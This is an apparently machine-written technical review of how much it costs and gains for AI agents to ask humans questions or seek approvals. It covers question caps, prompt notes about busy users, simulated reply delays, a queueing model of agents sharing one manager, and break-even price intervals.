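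Approvals are harder to cap than clarification questions. An agent that has used up its questions can usually guess at missing information and carry on. Once an agent has used up its approvals, the software must either let later actions through, which leaves the agent without oversight for the rest of the task, or block them, which may prevent the agent from finishing.

### One, two or three questions

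Zhang and colleagues tested caps of one, two and three questions on eight models in the four customer-service domains, with 382 test tasks and three runs of each. The savings below are measured in attention cost, which is the question count with the surcharges described earlier. The scores for the three caps, and the share that the agent keeps without asking, are calculated from the published differences.

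| Cap | Questions sent per task | Attention cost saved | Score, of 100 | Share of score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| None | 2.84 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports that caps keep 86–94% of the reward, but an agent that never asks keeps 72% by the same measure, because most of its score comes from work it can do alone. The last column removes that part. Asking without limit adds 14.0 points, and a cap of one question loses 7.1 of them, or about half. The paper makes this correction itself, but someone who read only the abstract would think that one question provides most of the benefit of asking.

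Subtracting each score from the next gives the worth of each permitted question. This is arithmetic on the published averages, not a result that the paper reports:

- permission for one question: 6.9 points
- permission for a second: 3.1 points
- permission for a third: 1.2 points
- removing the cap after that: 2.8 points

The 6.9-point gain from the first question depends on how well the agent works when it can't ask, and nobody tuned it for that. If tuning raised its score without questions by 3 points, allowing one question would add only 3.9, and a cap of one would keep about 35% of the total gain instead of 49%. The values for the second and third questions wouldn't change, because they come from comparisons between agents that can ask. The value for the third is still uncertain, because the losses under caps of two and three each have a margin of error of about a point, nearly as large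 as the difference between them.

Agents also often stop before they reach the cap, so raising it from two to three adds only 0.45 questions per task. The gain per question sent is about 8.2 points under a cap of one, 5.1 for the extra questions under a cap of two, 2.7 for those under a cap of three and 3.0 for those beyond it. The value of a question therefore falls quickly at first and then levels off. On these averages, a cap of two is the best of the five options only for someone who would charge between about 0.03 and 0.05 of a full score per question, so choosing a cap implicitly sets a charge per question.

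A cap also changes the kind of question asked. Without a cap, 76% of the optional requests are clarifications, 5% are confirmations and 19% ask the user to respond to a suggestion. Under a cap of one, 94% are clarifications, mainly because the other kinds tend to come later in a conversation. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about limiting requests for information but very little about limiting requests for consent.

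The averages also combine two different patterns. In shopping, one message keeps 93% of the gain from asking, because the agent can ask for several requirements at once. In retail, airline and telecom support, a cap of one keeps only 20–35% of the gain and a cap of three keeps 65–76%. The airline figure for a cap of one could be anywhere from 0% to 45%. The overall figure of 49% would therefore lead a developer of a support agent to expect too much from a single question.

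Models differ just as much. On telecom support, GPT-6 Astra scores 49 points without questions, then 65, 78 and 84 as the cap rises from one to three. It scores 81 with no cap, so a limit of three doesn't lower its score. GPT-4.1 scores 24 without questions, 25 under each of the three caps and 29 with no cap, when it asks more than five questions per task. Unlimited questions therefore add only five points, and any of the caps removes four of them. An experiment that tested only a cap of three would show consultation to be very useful for GPT-6 Astra and almost useless for GPT-4.1, but the result for GPT-4.1 would be partly due to the cap.

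### Using the allowance well

A capped agent may still ask the wrong questions. To improve its choices, Zhang and colleagues added the review described above, in which a second call to the same model checks each proposed question against a memory of earlier answers and can approve, replace or block it. Under the same caps, the review lowered attention cost by another 12.7% and the average score by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the study's judge rated 4 or lower out of 10, but only 5% of those rated 8 or higher.

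But on the shopping tasks, the review blocked questions the agent needed to ask. It treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences, so if a page listed the available waist sizes, the review treated her size as already known. With review, the agent asked nothing in 27% of shopping tasks, compared with 11% under the cap alone. Zhang and colleagues then required a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer that already contained the information. The average score of three GPT models rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

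Leaving a question unused can therefore be a mistake. Each shopper in these tasks had about seven requirements that the agent couldn't see, and agents with no cap on questions learned only 31% of them. An experimenter who rewards agents for asking fewer questions than the cap allows should also check what the agents failed to find out.

### Other caps and counts

A limit of three means different things in different benchmarks, because they cap different parts of the interaction. *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026), a test of software agents, caps queries, according to Zhang and colleagues. AskBench, which Zhao, Fang and Cheng introduced in *When and What to Ask* (2026), caps turns. It also penalises untargeted questions during training and measures redundant ones, but neither represents the burden on the user. τ-bench, the source of the retail and airline tasks, caps all the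 agent's actions, so each question uses up an action that the agent could have used on the task. This accounts for the agent's time but not the user's.

Training can reduce the number of questions without any cap. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes clarification questions about software bugs. It reads a bug report with some details removed and sends its questions before work begins. GPT-5 answers them from the complete report, and a separate coding agent then tries to fix the bug. On 250 reports, the results were:

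| Who writes the questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent sees the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

GPT-5 and CLARITI differ by 1.2 percentage points, or three bugs, so it seems fair to say that they do equally well and CLARITI asks 41% fewer questions. CLARITI's training reward doesn't penalize the number of questions. It averages four scores, which measure whether the questions avoid repeating information already in the bug report, are specific to the bug, can be answered by the user, and ask for the kind of information that matters most to a fix. Each score is a share or an average over all the questions, so only weak questions lower the reward. For a bug about stray spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting software's internal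 spacing, while CLARITI asked for a screenshot.

Asking fewer questions was not enough by itself to raise the share of bugs fixed by much. Before training on this reward, CLARITI asked 1.5 questions per report, and the agent fixed 24.2% of bugs, barely more than with no questions. A version trained without the score for answerable questions asked 2.5 per report, and the agent fixed 24.4%.

Two things limit what the comparison shows about caps. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 with a limit of three questions, so we can't separate the benefit of asking better questions from the benefit of dropping the worst ones. Each model also sends all its questions in one message, so an experimenter who charges per message, as Zhang and colleagues do, would charge both the same. CLARITI has an advantage only if the user's effort depends on how many questions she has to answer.

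### Describing the user as busy

Instead of limiting questions, an experimenter can tell the agent that the user's time is valuable and leave the decision to the agent. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks that require the agent to work with outside tools and data services. They removed important details from 100 tasks, ran each one three times and let the agent put questions to a simulated user. In three versions of the experiment, they added a note about the user to the agent's prompt:

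- The supervisor is sitting with the agent, waiting to answer, and the agent should not guess.
- The standard user is doing other work but is available, and the agent should ask if it lacks necessary information.
- The busy executive should not be disturbed unless going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and the agent should make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

The agent passed 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints when it couldn't ask questions. The table shows how much asking added to that score. The last column is the added score divided by the average number of questions per run, calculated from the published figures.

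| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Points added by asking | Points added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 38 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 29 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 | 30 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 40 |

The notes clearly worked. The agent asked the supervisor more than twice as many questions as the executive, and each question to the executive was worth more. The agent also partly considered how much the missing detail mattered. It asked the supervisor 0.99 questions per run on tasks that agents had consistently failed without the detail, and the executive 0.22 per run on tasks that agents had completed without it.

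The points added per question are a poor guide to which note is best, because an agent can raise that figure by asking only its most obvious question. The supervisor note produced 142 more questions and 8.9 more points than the executive note, or about 19 points for each extra question. With a charge of 0.05 of a full score per question, the supervisor version has a net gain of 0.21 and the executive version 0.15. The executive version has the higher net gain only when the charge is above about 0.19. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the gain per question without setting a charge for the user's time.

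It is also unclear whether the agent responded to the description of the user or to the direct instruction about when to ask, because each note contains both. The executive note even contains something close to a decision rule. The simulated user answers the same way in every version and is never actually busy. To learn whether the description matters, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the instruction the same.

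The choice of model can matter more than any of these notes. On software tasks, every model received the same prompt, which said that information might be missing and that the model could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, so a note to ask less often would have had nothing to reduce in Gemini 3 Flash.

### Telling the agent to ask sparingly

Zhang and colleagues compared caps with other methods, including a plain instruction to ask sparingly and briefly. Averaged over the eight models, the instruction lowered attention cost by 16% and the score by 2.4 points, while a cap of three lowered attention cost by 36% and the score by 2.8 points. The instruction barely changed the gain per unit of attention cost, so agents didn't become noticeably better at choosing what to ask.

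The average hides large differences between models. These are attention costs per task for four of them, averaged over the four domains:

| Model | No limit | Told to ask sparingly | Cap of three | Cap of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.95 | 2.05 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.72 | 5.62 | 3.59 | 1.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 3.31 | 3.44 | 2.36 | 1.08 |

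Telling the agent to ask sparingly cut GPT-6 Astra's cost by 30%, more than a cap of three questions did. Llama-4-Maverick's cost rose slightly overall, and by about a third on telecom support. With a cap of one question, the costs of all four models fell to between 1.1 and 1.3 units, from between 3 and nearly 7.

For GPT-6 Astra, the instruction was a reasonable substitute for a cap. The model scored about 72 points either way, and was charged 2.05 units when told to ask sparingly and 2.19 under a cap of two questions. Unlike the cap, the instruction lets the agent ask a fourth question in the rare task that needs it. But nobody could have known in advance that the instruction would work for this model and fail for another.

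A prompt can also state the cost as a number. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. A number at least implies a correct response, here the 75% threshold worked out earlier. But the statement barely changed the behaviour of one model that ran without extended reasoning, though it clearly changed another's. An experimenter who writes a price into the prompt therefore has to check whether the agent acts on it, by measuring how often it consults the human with and without the statement.

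### Control requires enforcement

A charge for questions can fail to limit them even when the agent's decision rule includes it. Zhang and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule so that the agent would ask a clarification question only if it expected the answer to raise the probability of its best interpretation of the request by more than 0.27. Attention cost rose by 4%. The agent's estimates were generous, and 82% of the best questions it considered passed the threshold. Confirmations and suggestions didn't go through the check. In the support tasks, a question that still failed the check after two revisions went to the user anyway.

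A follow-up with three GPT models made the check binding and applied it to every optional request. A threshold of 0.50 then cut the average from 3.40 questions per task to 1.73, and 0.65 cut it to 0.44. So a threshold controls how often an agent asks if the software blocks the requests that fall below it. The thresholds still did worse than a simple cap, which earned 4.2 and 3.0 more points at the same attention cost. Among approved questions, the agent's estimate of a question's value did not correlate with the judge's rating, so the threshold removed good questions along with bad ones. This is evidence against the adapted rule but not the original, which estimates the expected gain in score rather than in probability.

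Only methods that block questions outside the model control how often the agent asks. A cap guarantees a maximum for each task, while a binding threshold limits only the average. Prompts, user descriptions and training like CLARITI's influence the number of questions, but the experimenter has to count them to learn by how much. Zhang and colleagues always introduced the notice in the prompt and the blocking together, so their evidence for caps doesn't separate the two effects. Testing the same cap with the notice alone and with the blocking alone would show how much of the saving comes from each.

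## Simulating slow answers and a busy human

Simulated humans usually answer at once. A scripted answer takes no time, and experiments don't count the few seconds a language model takes. In *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025), a study of dialogue agents that time their own replies, the GPT-4 prompt for the simulated user specifies that the user responds "without any delay". *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tests assistants that guide a simulated user through activities such as cooking. Its clock keeps running while the assistant prepares advice, so slow advice may come too late, but the clock stops while the language model playing the user decides what to do.

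This is reasonable in a study of the assistant's speed, but in a comparison of gated and autonomous agents, it removes one of the main disadvantages of gating, because the task never has to wait for anyone.

### Working time and waiting time

Suppose the shopper takes 40 seconds to answer a question about milk but doesn't look at her phone for two hours. Her working time is 40 seconds, and the task's waiting time is about two hours. The prices discussed so far cover only her work, so an experimenter who cares about delay needs a second price:

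**net score = task score − price × human work − delay price × waiting time**

In the 100-task example, with a charge of 0.05 per question and approvals left out, the gated agent leads by 0.68 to 0.60. If it stops for each of its two questions and each answer takes two hours, the average task finishes four hours later. The lead of 0.08 then disappears if the charge for each hour of delay is 0.02 of a solved task or more. The right charge is probably lower than that for ordering next week's groceries and far higher for fixing a website that is down.

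The waiting time depends on whether the agent stops until the reply arrives (a *blocking* question) or can do something else in the meantime (a *non-blocking* question). An approval blocks the action it concerns, since the agent can't pay before the shopper says yes, but the agent may be able to work on another part of the task.

An agent can also start on the part it asked about before the answer comes, and correct itself later. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), agents began a maths problem with a detail missing and received it after a set number of reasoning steps. They could use the detail mid-reasoning, but the later it came, the less accurate they were. In a version with images, some corrections arrived after the agent had answered.

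An experimenter can add reply times to stored runs afterwards if every question is blocking and nothing else changes during the wait. If questions are non-blocking, the experimenter has to simulate the delay during the run, because it changes what the agent has done by the time the answer arrives.

### A simulator's speed and a person's

The simulator's own response time may be a poor substitute for a human's. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured response times for a language model that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands. Their system first runs each command in a sandbox that can undo it, then shows the approver a report of what changed. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and 95% took no more than 6.4 seconds. The other automated approvers they timed had median times from almost zero, for a checker based on fixed rules, to 3.9 seconds.

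The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically took 16 to 39 seconds, even though they were already looking at the screen. More information slowed them down. But the language model's median time was about the same with or without the report of effects, and its slowest approvals were faster with the report.

The agent in the study by Wu and colleagues needed about ten approvals per task, so the machine approver delayed each task by roughly half a minute. A person who took ten minutes to respond to each request would delay it by more than an hour and a half.

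Some simulations add a human-like delay. In *Time to Talk* (2025), a language model playing the party game Mafia waits one second for each word of its message, to simulate the time a person would need to type it. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) calculates the user's reply time as a fixed pause for thought plus the length of the reply divided by a typing speed. It rejects using the simulator's actual running time because models and people work at different speeds. If the pause were five seconds and the typing speed one word per second, a 20-word reply would take 25 seconds. Both methods model a person who is at the keyboard and has nothing else to do.

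Measured reply times would be better, but adequate ones are hard to find. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The developers often took so long to send their next message that the model provider had already discarded its temporary copy of the conversation. But these pauses come after the agent has finished a request, when the developer may be testing the code or at lunch, so they don't show how long an agent waits for an answer in the middle of a task.

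Logs may contain few such answers anyway. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Logs can also be misleading because agent software sends automatic reminders and other messages labelled as coming from the user. In the sessions behind *TraceDance* (2026), users wrote 75% of the messages labelled as theirs in Claude Code but only 31% in OpenClaw, another agent. A company with its own logs could remove the automatic messages and time the replies to questions and approval requests, though its figures might not suit a workplace where people check in more or less often.

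### A model of a person who comes and goes

Without good measurements, an experimenter can still work out how much the delay matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) does this with a mathematical model. In its running example, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent needs to learn one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which it may find in old records or get from the manager. It also has some *independent work*, such as collecting suppliers' prices, that doesn't depend on the requirement. A task is complete when the agent has finished this work and knows the requirement.

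Time is divided into periods, and each period has four stages:

1. The agents can submit questions, before anyone knows whether the manager is available.
2. The manager is available with probability a. If she is, she can answer one waiting question.
3. Each agent searches the records, does one unit of independent work or waits.
4. The results take effect. If a search has found the requirement, the agent withdraws any question it has waiting.

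The manager's availability in one period doesn't affect her availability in the next. A single question therefore waits 1/a periods on average, which is one period if she is always available and four if a = 0.25.

A search may fail because it missed the requirement or because the records don't contain it. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

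q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, about 21% for the second and about 14% for the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the requirement.

The model has four charges:

- w, the delay weight, for each period in which a task is unfinished
- c for each search
- κ for each question submitted, to cover the interruption
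- η for each answer, to cover the manager's effort

The total cost is the sum of these charges over all tasks. A question that the agent withdraws in time incurs κ but not η.

### One question at four prices

A hypothetical task has two units of independent work, a delay weight of 1, a submission charge of 0.1 and an answer charge of 0.5. The agent can't search, so it has to ask the human.

If the agent asks first, it can work while it waits. The task takes two periods unless the manager still hasn't answered by then. If the manager answers with probability a in each period, the chance of this is (1 − a)² and the remaining wait averages 1/a, so the expected time is 2 + (1 − a)²/a periods. At a = 0.25, this is 2 + 0.5625 × 4 = 4.25 periods. If the agent finishes its work before asking, the expected time is 2 + 1/a, or 6 periods.

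| Manager available | Ask first | Ask after the work |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time (a = 0.25) | 4.25 + 0.6 = 4.85 | 6 + 0.6 = 6.6 |
| Always (a = 1) | 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 | 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 |

If the original request had included the requirement, the task would have cost 2. The question therefore adds 2.85 or 4.6 when the manager is available a quarter of the time, and 0.6 or 1.6 when she is always available. Each of these amounts includes the same 0.6 charge for bothering her, but the totals differ, so a fixed charge per question can be right for only one of the four cases.

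Asking first helps only if the question is non-blocking. If the software stops the agent whenever it asks, the agent waits four periods on average and then works for two, for a total of six again. If the simulated human answers while the clock is stopped, the total is 2.6 whether the agent asks early or late, so asking early earns no credit.

Availability can also decide whether the agent should ask at all. The model by Wang and colleagues doesn't allow guessing, but suppose the agent in this example can guess the requirement, with a 60% chance of being right, and finish in two periods. Its expected cost is then 2 plus 0.4 times the error cost. With a manager who is always available, asking first has a lower expected cost if the error cost is above 1.5. With one who is available a quarter of the time, the error cost must be above about 7.1, or above 11.5 if the agent asks only after the work.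 At an error cost of 5, the gated agent would do better in a test with an always-available simulated human, but a company whose managers are often in meetings would be better off with the autonomous one.

### When asking more costs less

An agent that can search has to choose between its own time and the manager's. Suppose it has finished its other work, its question is waiting and the manager is unavailable. Another search is worthwhile if:

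**q(k) × (η + w/a) > c**

A successful search saves the answer charge and the expected wait. These total 4.5 if a = 0.25 and 1.5 if a = 1, with the charges above. An agent should therefore search harder when the manager is rarely available.

Independent work can have the opposite effect. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the records contain the requirement half the time, and one search settles whether they do. The manager is available half the time. The charge is 0.1 for a search and 1 for each of the other three items. An agent with no independent work left should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager has to answer 50% of the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask first. If the manager is available, the agent works while she answers, and if not, it searches. She then has to answer 75% of the time. This agent asks first because it can't work while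 it searches.

The second agent needs software that lets it search after asking and then withdraw its question. Without that, its best option is to search first, which has an expected cost of 3.60, and the manager answers 50% of the time. With withdrawal, the expected cost falls to 3.55, but the manager answers 75% of the time. An experimenter who counted only answers would conclude that the design with withdrawal is worse, despite its lower expected cost.

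But the manager gets more questions under the design with the lower total charge. The charges for questions and answers rise by 0.75, while faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05. If the delay weight were below about 0.93 instead of 1, asking early would no longer lower the total. Whether the manager should put up with more questions so that purchases finish sooner depends on the value placed on her time, which is an assumption in the model.

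### Several agents sharing one person

With several agents, answering one question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule is always optimal if it scores each question from its own task alone and has the manager answer the highest-scoring question first. Their proof uses an example with three tasks, in which the manager is always available and no independent work remains. The charges are 0.01 for each search, 0.05 for submitting a question and 0.05 for answering one.

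| Task | Delay weight | Chance that a search finds the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B exist, the manager should answer A first while B's agent searches, because A is the urgent task and B loses little by waiting. The expected total cost is then 6.100, compared with 6.135 if she answers B first.

Adding C reverses the better order. If the manager answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will then need her. If she answers B first while A's agent searches, A's search will probably succeed, and only C will still need her. The expected total cost is now 7.650 if she answers A first and 7.360 if she answers B first. A and B have not changed, so no score computed from each task alone could rank A first without C and B first with C.

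Adding a third task rarely reverses the order of the other two. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, it did so in 2.0% of cases and changed which question the manager should answer first in 0.8%. The more common problem is that an agent ignores the delay it causes for others when it works out its own best plan.

The *Pairwise Coordination Policy*, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, charges for that delay. It first computes the lowest expected cost of each task if it had a manager to itself, Vᵢ, and of each pair of tasks sharing one manager, Vᵢⱼ. The price of sharing is the difference:

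**Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ**

If neither task can proceed without an answer from the manager, this price is the smaller delay weight divided by a. For example, suppose the delay weights are 4 and 1 and the manager is available half the time (a = 0.5). She should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, with a delay weight of 1 per period, so the price is 2.

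The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the individual costs and the prices for all pairs. In each period, it picks the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost, then observes what happened and recalculates. It is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their requirement. When no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

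When agents share a manager, a search can be worthwhile that wouldn't be for an agent on its own. Suppose a search carries a charge of 1.5 and succeeds 24% of the time, the manager is available a quarter of the time, and the other charges are those from the single-task example. For an agent on its own with no other work, a success saves 4.5, so the search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 and the agent should wait for the manager instead. If another agent is also waiting for the manager and can't search, a success also spares that agent four periods of delay on average, which raises the saving to 8.5. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than its charge.

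### Synthetic results

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks that varied in amount of work, search cost and availability. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% in the worst case. They also compared the policy with three common rules and with a more careful policy that plans for each agent as if that agent had the manager to itself.

| Policy compared | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
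|---|---|
| Ask about the most urgent task first, never search | 18.2% |
| Ask in random order, never search | 30.6% |
| Finish the work, search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Plan for each agent separately | 1.1% |

Most of the 18–31% saving over the simple rules therefore comes from deciding sensibly when each agent should search or ask. Charging for shared attention adds only about 1% in groups this small, but it adds more in larger ones. In another test, the saving over separate planning rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

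How close the simple rules come to the optimum also depends on how often the manager is available. Asking about the most urgent task first gave a cost 6.3% above the optimum when she was always available and 60.1% above it when she was available a quarter of the time.

### The language-model case study

In the synthetic test, search results came from random draws. For a case study, Wang and colleagues had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out the tasks. Each agent had to find which of four suppliers was the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit it didn't know. Its independent work was to extract the current quotes from a list that included outdated ones and calculate the full cost of each offer. A search returned six documents. If it succeeded, one document contained the real limit and the others were decoys, such as drafts and limits for other purchases. A scripted human supplied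 the correct limit when asked.

The policy under test determined whether the agents searched, worked or asked a human. The experiment ran each policy on ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings, with the same documents, search results and human availability. The table shows the average total cost per set.

| Human available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Separate planning | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
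|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy had the lowest cost, or tied for it, in every setting. Charging for shared attention made a difference only in the last setting, where the human was scarce and searching had a high cost. There the separately planned agents never searched, for the reason shown in the earlier calculation. Under the pairwise policy, the agents searched 3.6 times per set and asked three questions instead of four. The average saving was 11.2%, close to the 9.4% the model predicts.

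Ten sets per setting are too few to trust the smaller differences, because the cost depends heavily on when the human is available. In the third row, always asking had a lower cost than searching once (42.1 against 44.5), but its expected cost, calculated from the model, is higher (42.65 against 40.25). Searching once is therefore the better rule in that setting, though it is much worse than always asking when the human is always available. An experimenter who simulates absences needs to draw many random schedules of absence or calculate the expected cost directly.

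The agents made no mistakes at any step, including all 640 choices of supplier. Agent errors therefore don't affect the comparison of policies, but the case study also shows no gain in task success from consulting a human. It has no autonomous configuration for comparison either, because the agents never guess.

### The assumptions behind the savings

The model assumes that every answer from the human and every requirement found by a search is correct. Asking is worth less if the manager sometimes gives the wrong delivery limit, and searching is worth less if the records contain an old one. In either case, the task may need repair.

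The policy also needs values for p, α and a. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong values on 144 of the synthetic sets. The average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but the cost in one set was 10.3% above the optimum. Both figures come from underestimating the human's availability by 0.2, and in that case separate planning did better on average. Few reply times have been measured, so a is probably the value an experimenter is least sure of.

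The charges are also assumptions, and the delay weight has the largest effect on the total cost. When agents in the case study always ask and the human is available a quarter of the time, the expected cost is 42.65, of which 40.25 comes from delay and only 2.4 from the human's work. Doubling the charges for questions and answers would raise the total by less than 6%.

### One agent and one idle human

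The usual experiment pairs one agent with one simulated human who has nothing else to do, so it leaves out the delay when several agents share a human. In the case study, with a human who is available a quarter of the time, one agent that asks first has an expected cost of 4.85, as in the worked example. Four such agents, each with its own human, would have a total cost of 19.4. When four agents share one human and always ask, the total is 42.65, because the tasks finish after 4.25, 8, 12 and 16 periods on average. Even if the human is always available, sharing raises the total from 10.4 to 13.4. An autonomous agent doesn't join the queue, so sharing a human puts only the gated agents at a disadvantage.

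This calculation may exaggerate the problem, because it assumes the human can answer only one question per period. Wang and colleagues point out that people often check in for a while and answer several questions at once. If all four agents asked at the start, and the human could answer all four questions whenever she was available, each task would take 4.25 periods and the total would be 19.4 again. Experimenters who simulate a busy person therefore have to decide both how often she is available and how many questions she can answer each time.

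## Testing whether the verdict depends on the price

The autonomous agent wins the 100-task example when each question or approval is charged at 0.05, but it might not win at 0.02. To find out, the experimenter has to vary the price, and the right way to do that depends on whether the price affected what the agent did.

### Re-scoring and re-running

If the price enters only the final score, the agent would have behaved the same way at any other price, so anyone with the logs can put a new λ into the net-score formula and recalculate the result. This is called *re-scoring*. Zhang and colleagues re-scored 91,500 stored sessions under several definitions of human cost. They could do this without new runs because their agents knew the question cap but not the price. Testing a different cap would have required running the agents again.

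Re-scoring isn't enough if the agent read the price in its prompt, used it as a threshold or trained on it. The experimenter then has to run both configurations again at each price, and retune them if they were tuned the first time. ReHAC has to be trained and run again because its training reward contains λ. The price sweep by Dong and colleagues also needs new runs, because their agent compares every question with c. For the simpler methods in that comparison, they searched again for the best setting at each price.

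Re-scoring a price-aware agent at a new price without rerunning it can give the wrong verdict. Suppose the gated agent in the 100-task example is told that a question costs 0.05, asks one per task and solves 75 tasks. Re-scored at 0.20, it gets 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 and loses to the autonomous agent's 0.60. But if it had been told the price was 0.20, it might have asked only in the ten tasks where it was most uncertain, and solved 64. Its net score would then have been 0.64 − 0.02 = 0.62, higher than the autonomous agent's.

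A fixed agent's net score falls in a straight line as the price rises. A perfectly tuned agent could copy any fixed agent at any price, so its score never lies below any of those lines. Re-scoring a price-aware agent's existing run at a new price therefore tends to understate how well gating could do at that price. If the re-scored agent wins, the verdict is fairly safe, but if it loses, only a new run can settle the question. Real tuning is imperfect, and the experimenter should do it on separate tasks, because the best of nine settings on the test tasks may owe part of its score to luck.

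### Break-even prices and minutes

A published result should first give task success and human work separately, so that readers can apply their own price. In the 100-task example, gating gains 0.18 and uses two questions and three approvals per task. The break-even price depends on which work the experimenter counts:

| Work charged | Calculation | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.18 / 2 | 0.09 |
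| Questions and approvals | 0.18 / 5 | 0.036 |
| Questions, approvals and a repair cost of 1 per failed task | (0.18 + 0.18) / 5 | 0.072 |

Charging for repairs doubles the gain because the gated agent has 18 fewer failures to repair, and each repair is charged at the value of a solved task.

The break-even charge of 0.036 of a task per request is easier to judge when converted into time. If a solved task is worth $50, the charge is $1.80. If human time costs $1 a minute, the gated agent wins as long as requests take less than 1.8 minutes on average. The limit is 4.5 minutes if only questions count and 3.6 minutes if the repair cost is included.

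The conversion also exposes unreasonable assumptions. A repair cost of 1 means each failed task takes 50 minutes to fix. If 10 minutes is more realistic, the repair cost is 0.2, the break-even price is 0.18 × 1.2 / 5 = 0.043, and the limit is about 2.2 minutes.

The volunteers in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues typically decided well within all of these limits. But if a busy person also needs five minutes after each request to get back to her own work, the autonomous agent wins in all three rows. The value of the task matters as much as the time. For a task worth $500, the limit of 1.8 minutes rises to 18 minutes.

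### An interval for the break-even price

All of this treats 60 and 78 as exact, but another 100 tasks would have given different numbers. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the gain is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) = 0.064

The 95% interval for the gain is 0.18 ± 0.126, or 0.054 to 0.306. Dividing by five requests gives a break-even price between about 0.011 and 0.061. In time, the limit of 1.8 minutes could be as low as about half a minute or as high as about three minutes. The price of 0.05 lies inside the break-even range, so the autonomous agent's win at that price could be luck.

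Both agents normally attempt the same tasks, which helps make the estimate more precise. If the gated agent solves 22 tasks that the autonomous one fails, and fails 4 that the autonomous one solves, the standard error of the gain is 0.048 and the interval for the break-even price narrows to between 0.017 and 0.055, which still includes 0.05. If the same pattern held, the experiment would need about 180 tasks to exclude 0.05.

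These calculations assume that the gated agent makes exactly five requests in every task. If the number varies, the break-even price is a ratio of two uncertain quantities, and dividing the ends of one interval by a fixed number no longer works. Edgar Fieller's method, from a 1954 paper on interval estimation, deals with this by testing each possible price. Let D be the gain in success and W the extra human work. At price λ, the gated agent's lead in net score is D − λW. The interval contains every λ at which that lead is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

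**(D − λW)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_D² − 2λ s_DW + λ² s_W²)**

Here s_D and s_W are the standard errors of D and W, and s_DW is their covariance, which is positive if samples with more requests tend to have larger gains. Solving the quadratic gives the ends of the interval. With a standard error of 0.2 for the five requests and no covariance, the interval is 0.011 to 0.062, almost the same as before, because uncertainty about the amount of human work has little effect on the interval when that amount is clearly far from zero.

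When two gated agents ask about equally often, the Fieller interval for the break-even price can take an unusual form. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization*, which deals with the same problem in genetics, lists three possible forms: an ordinary interval, everything outside an interval, or an unbounded interval. In an invented example, one gated agent solves 0.15 more tasks than another (standard error 0.05) and asks 0.1 more questions (standard error 0.1). The break-even price is then either above 0.33 or below −1.38. A negative value means that the more successful agent also asks less, so it wins at every price. In both cases, the more successful agent wins at any price from zero to 0.33.

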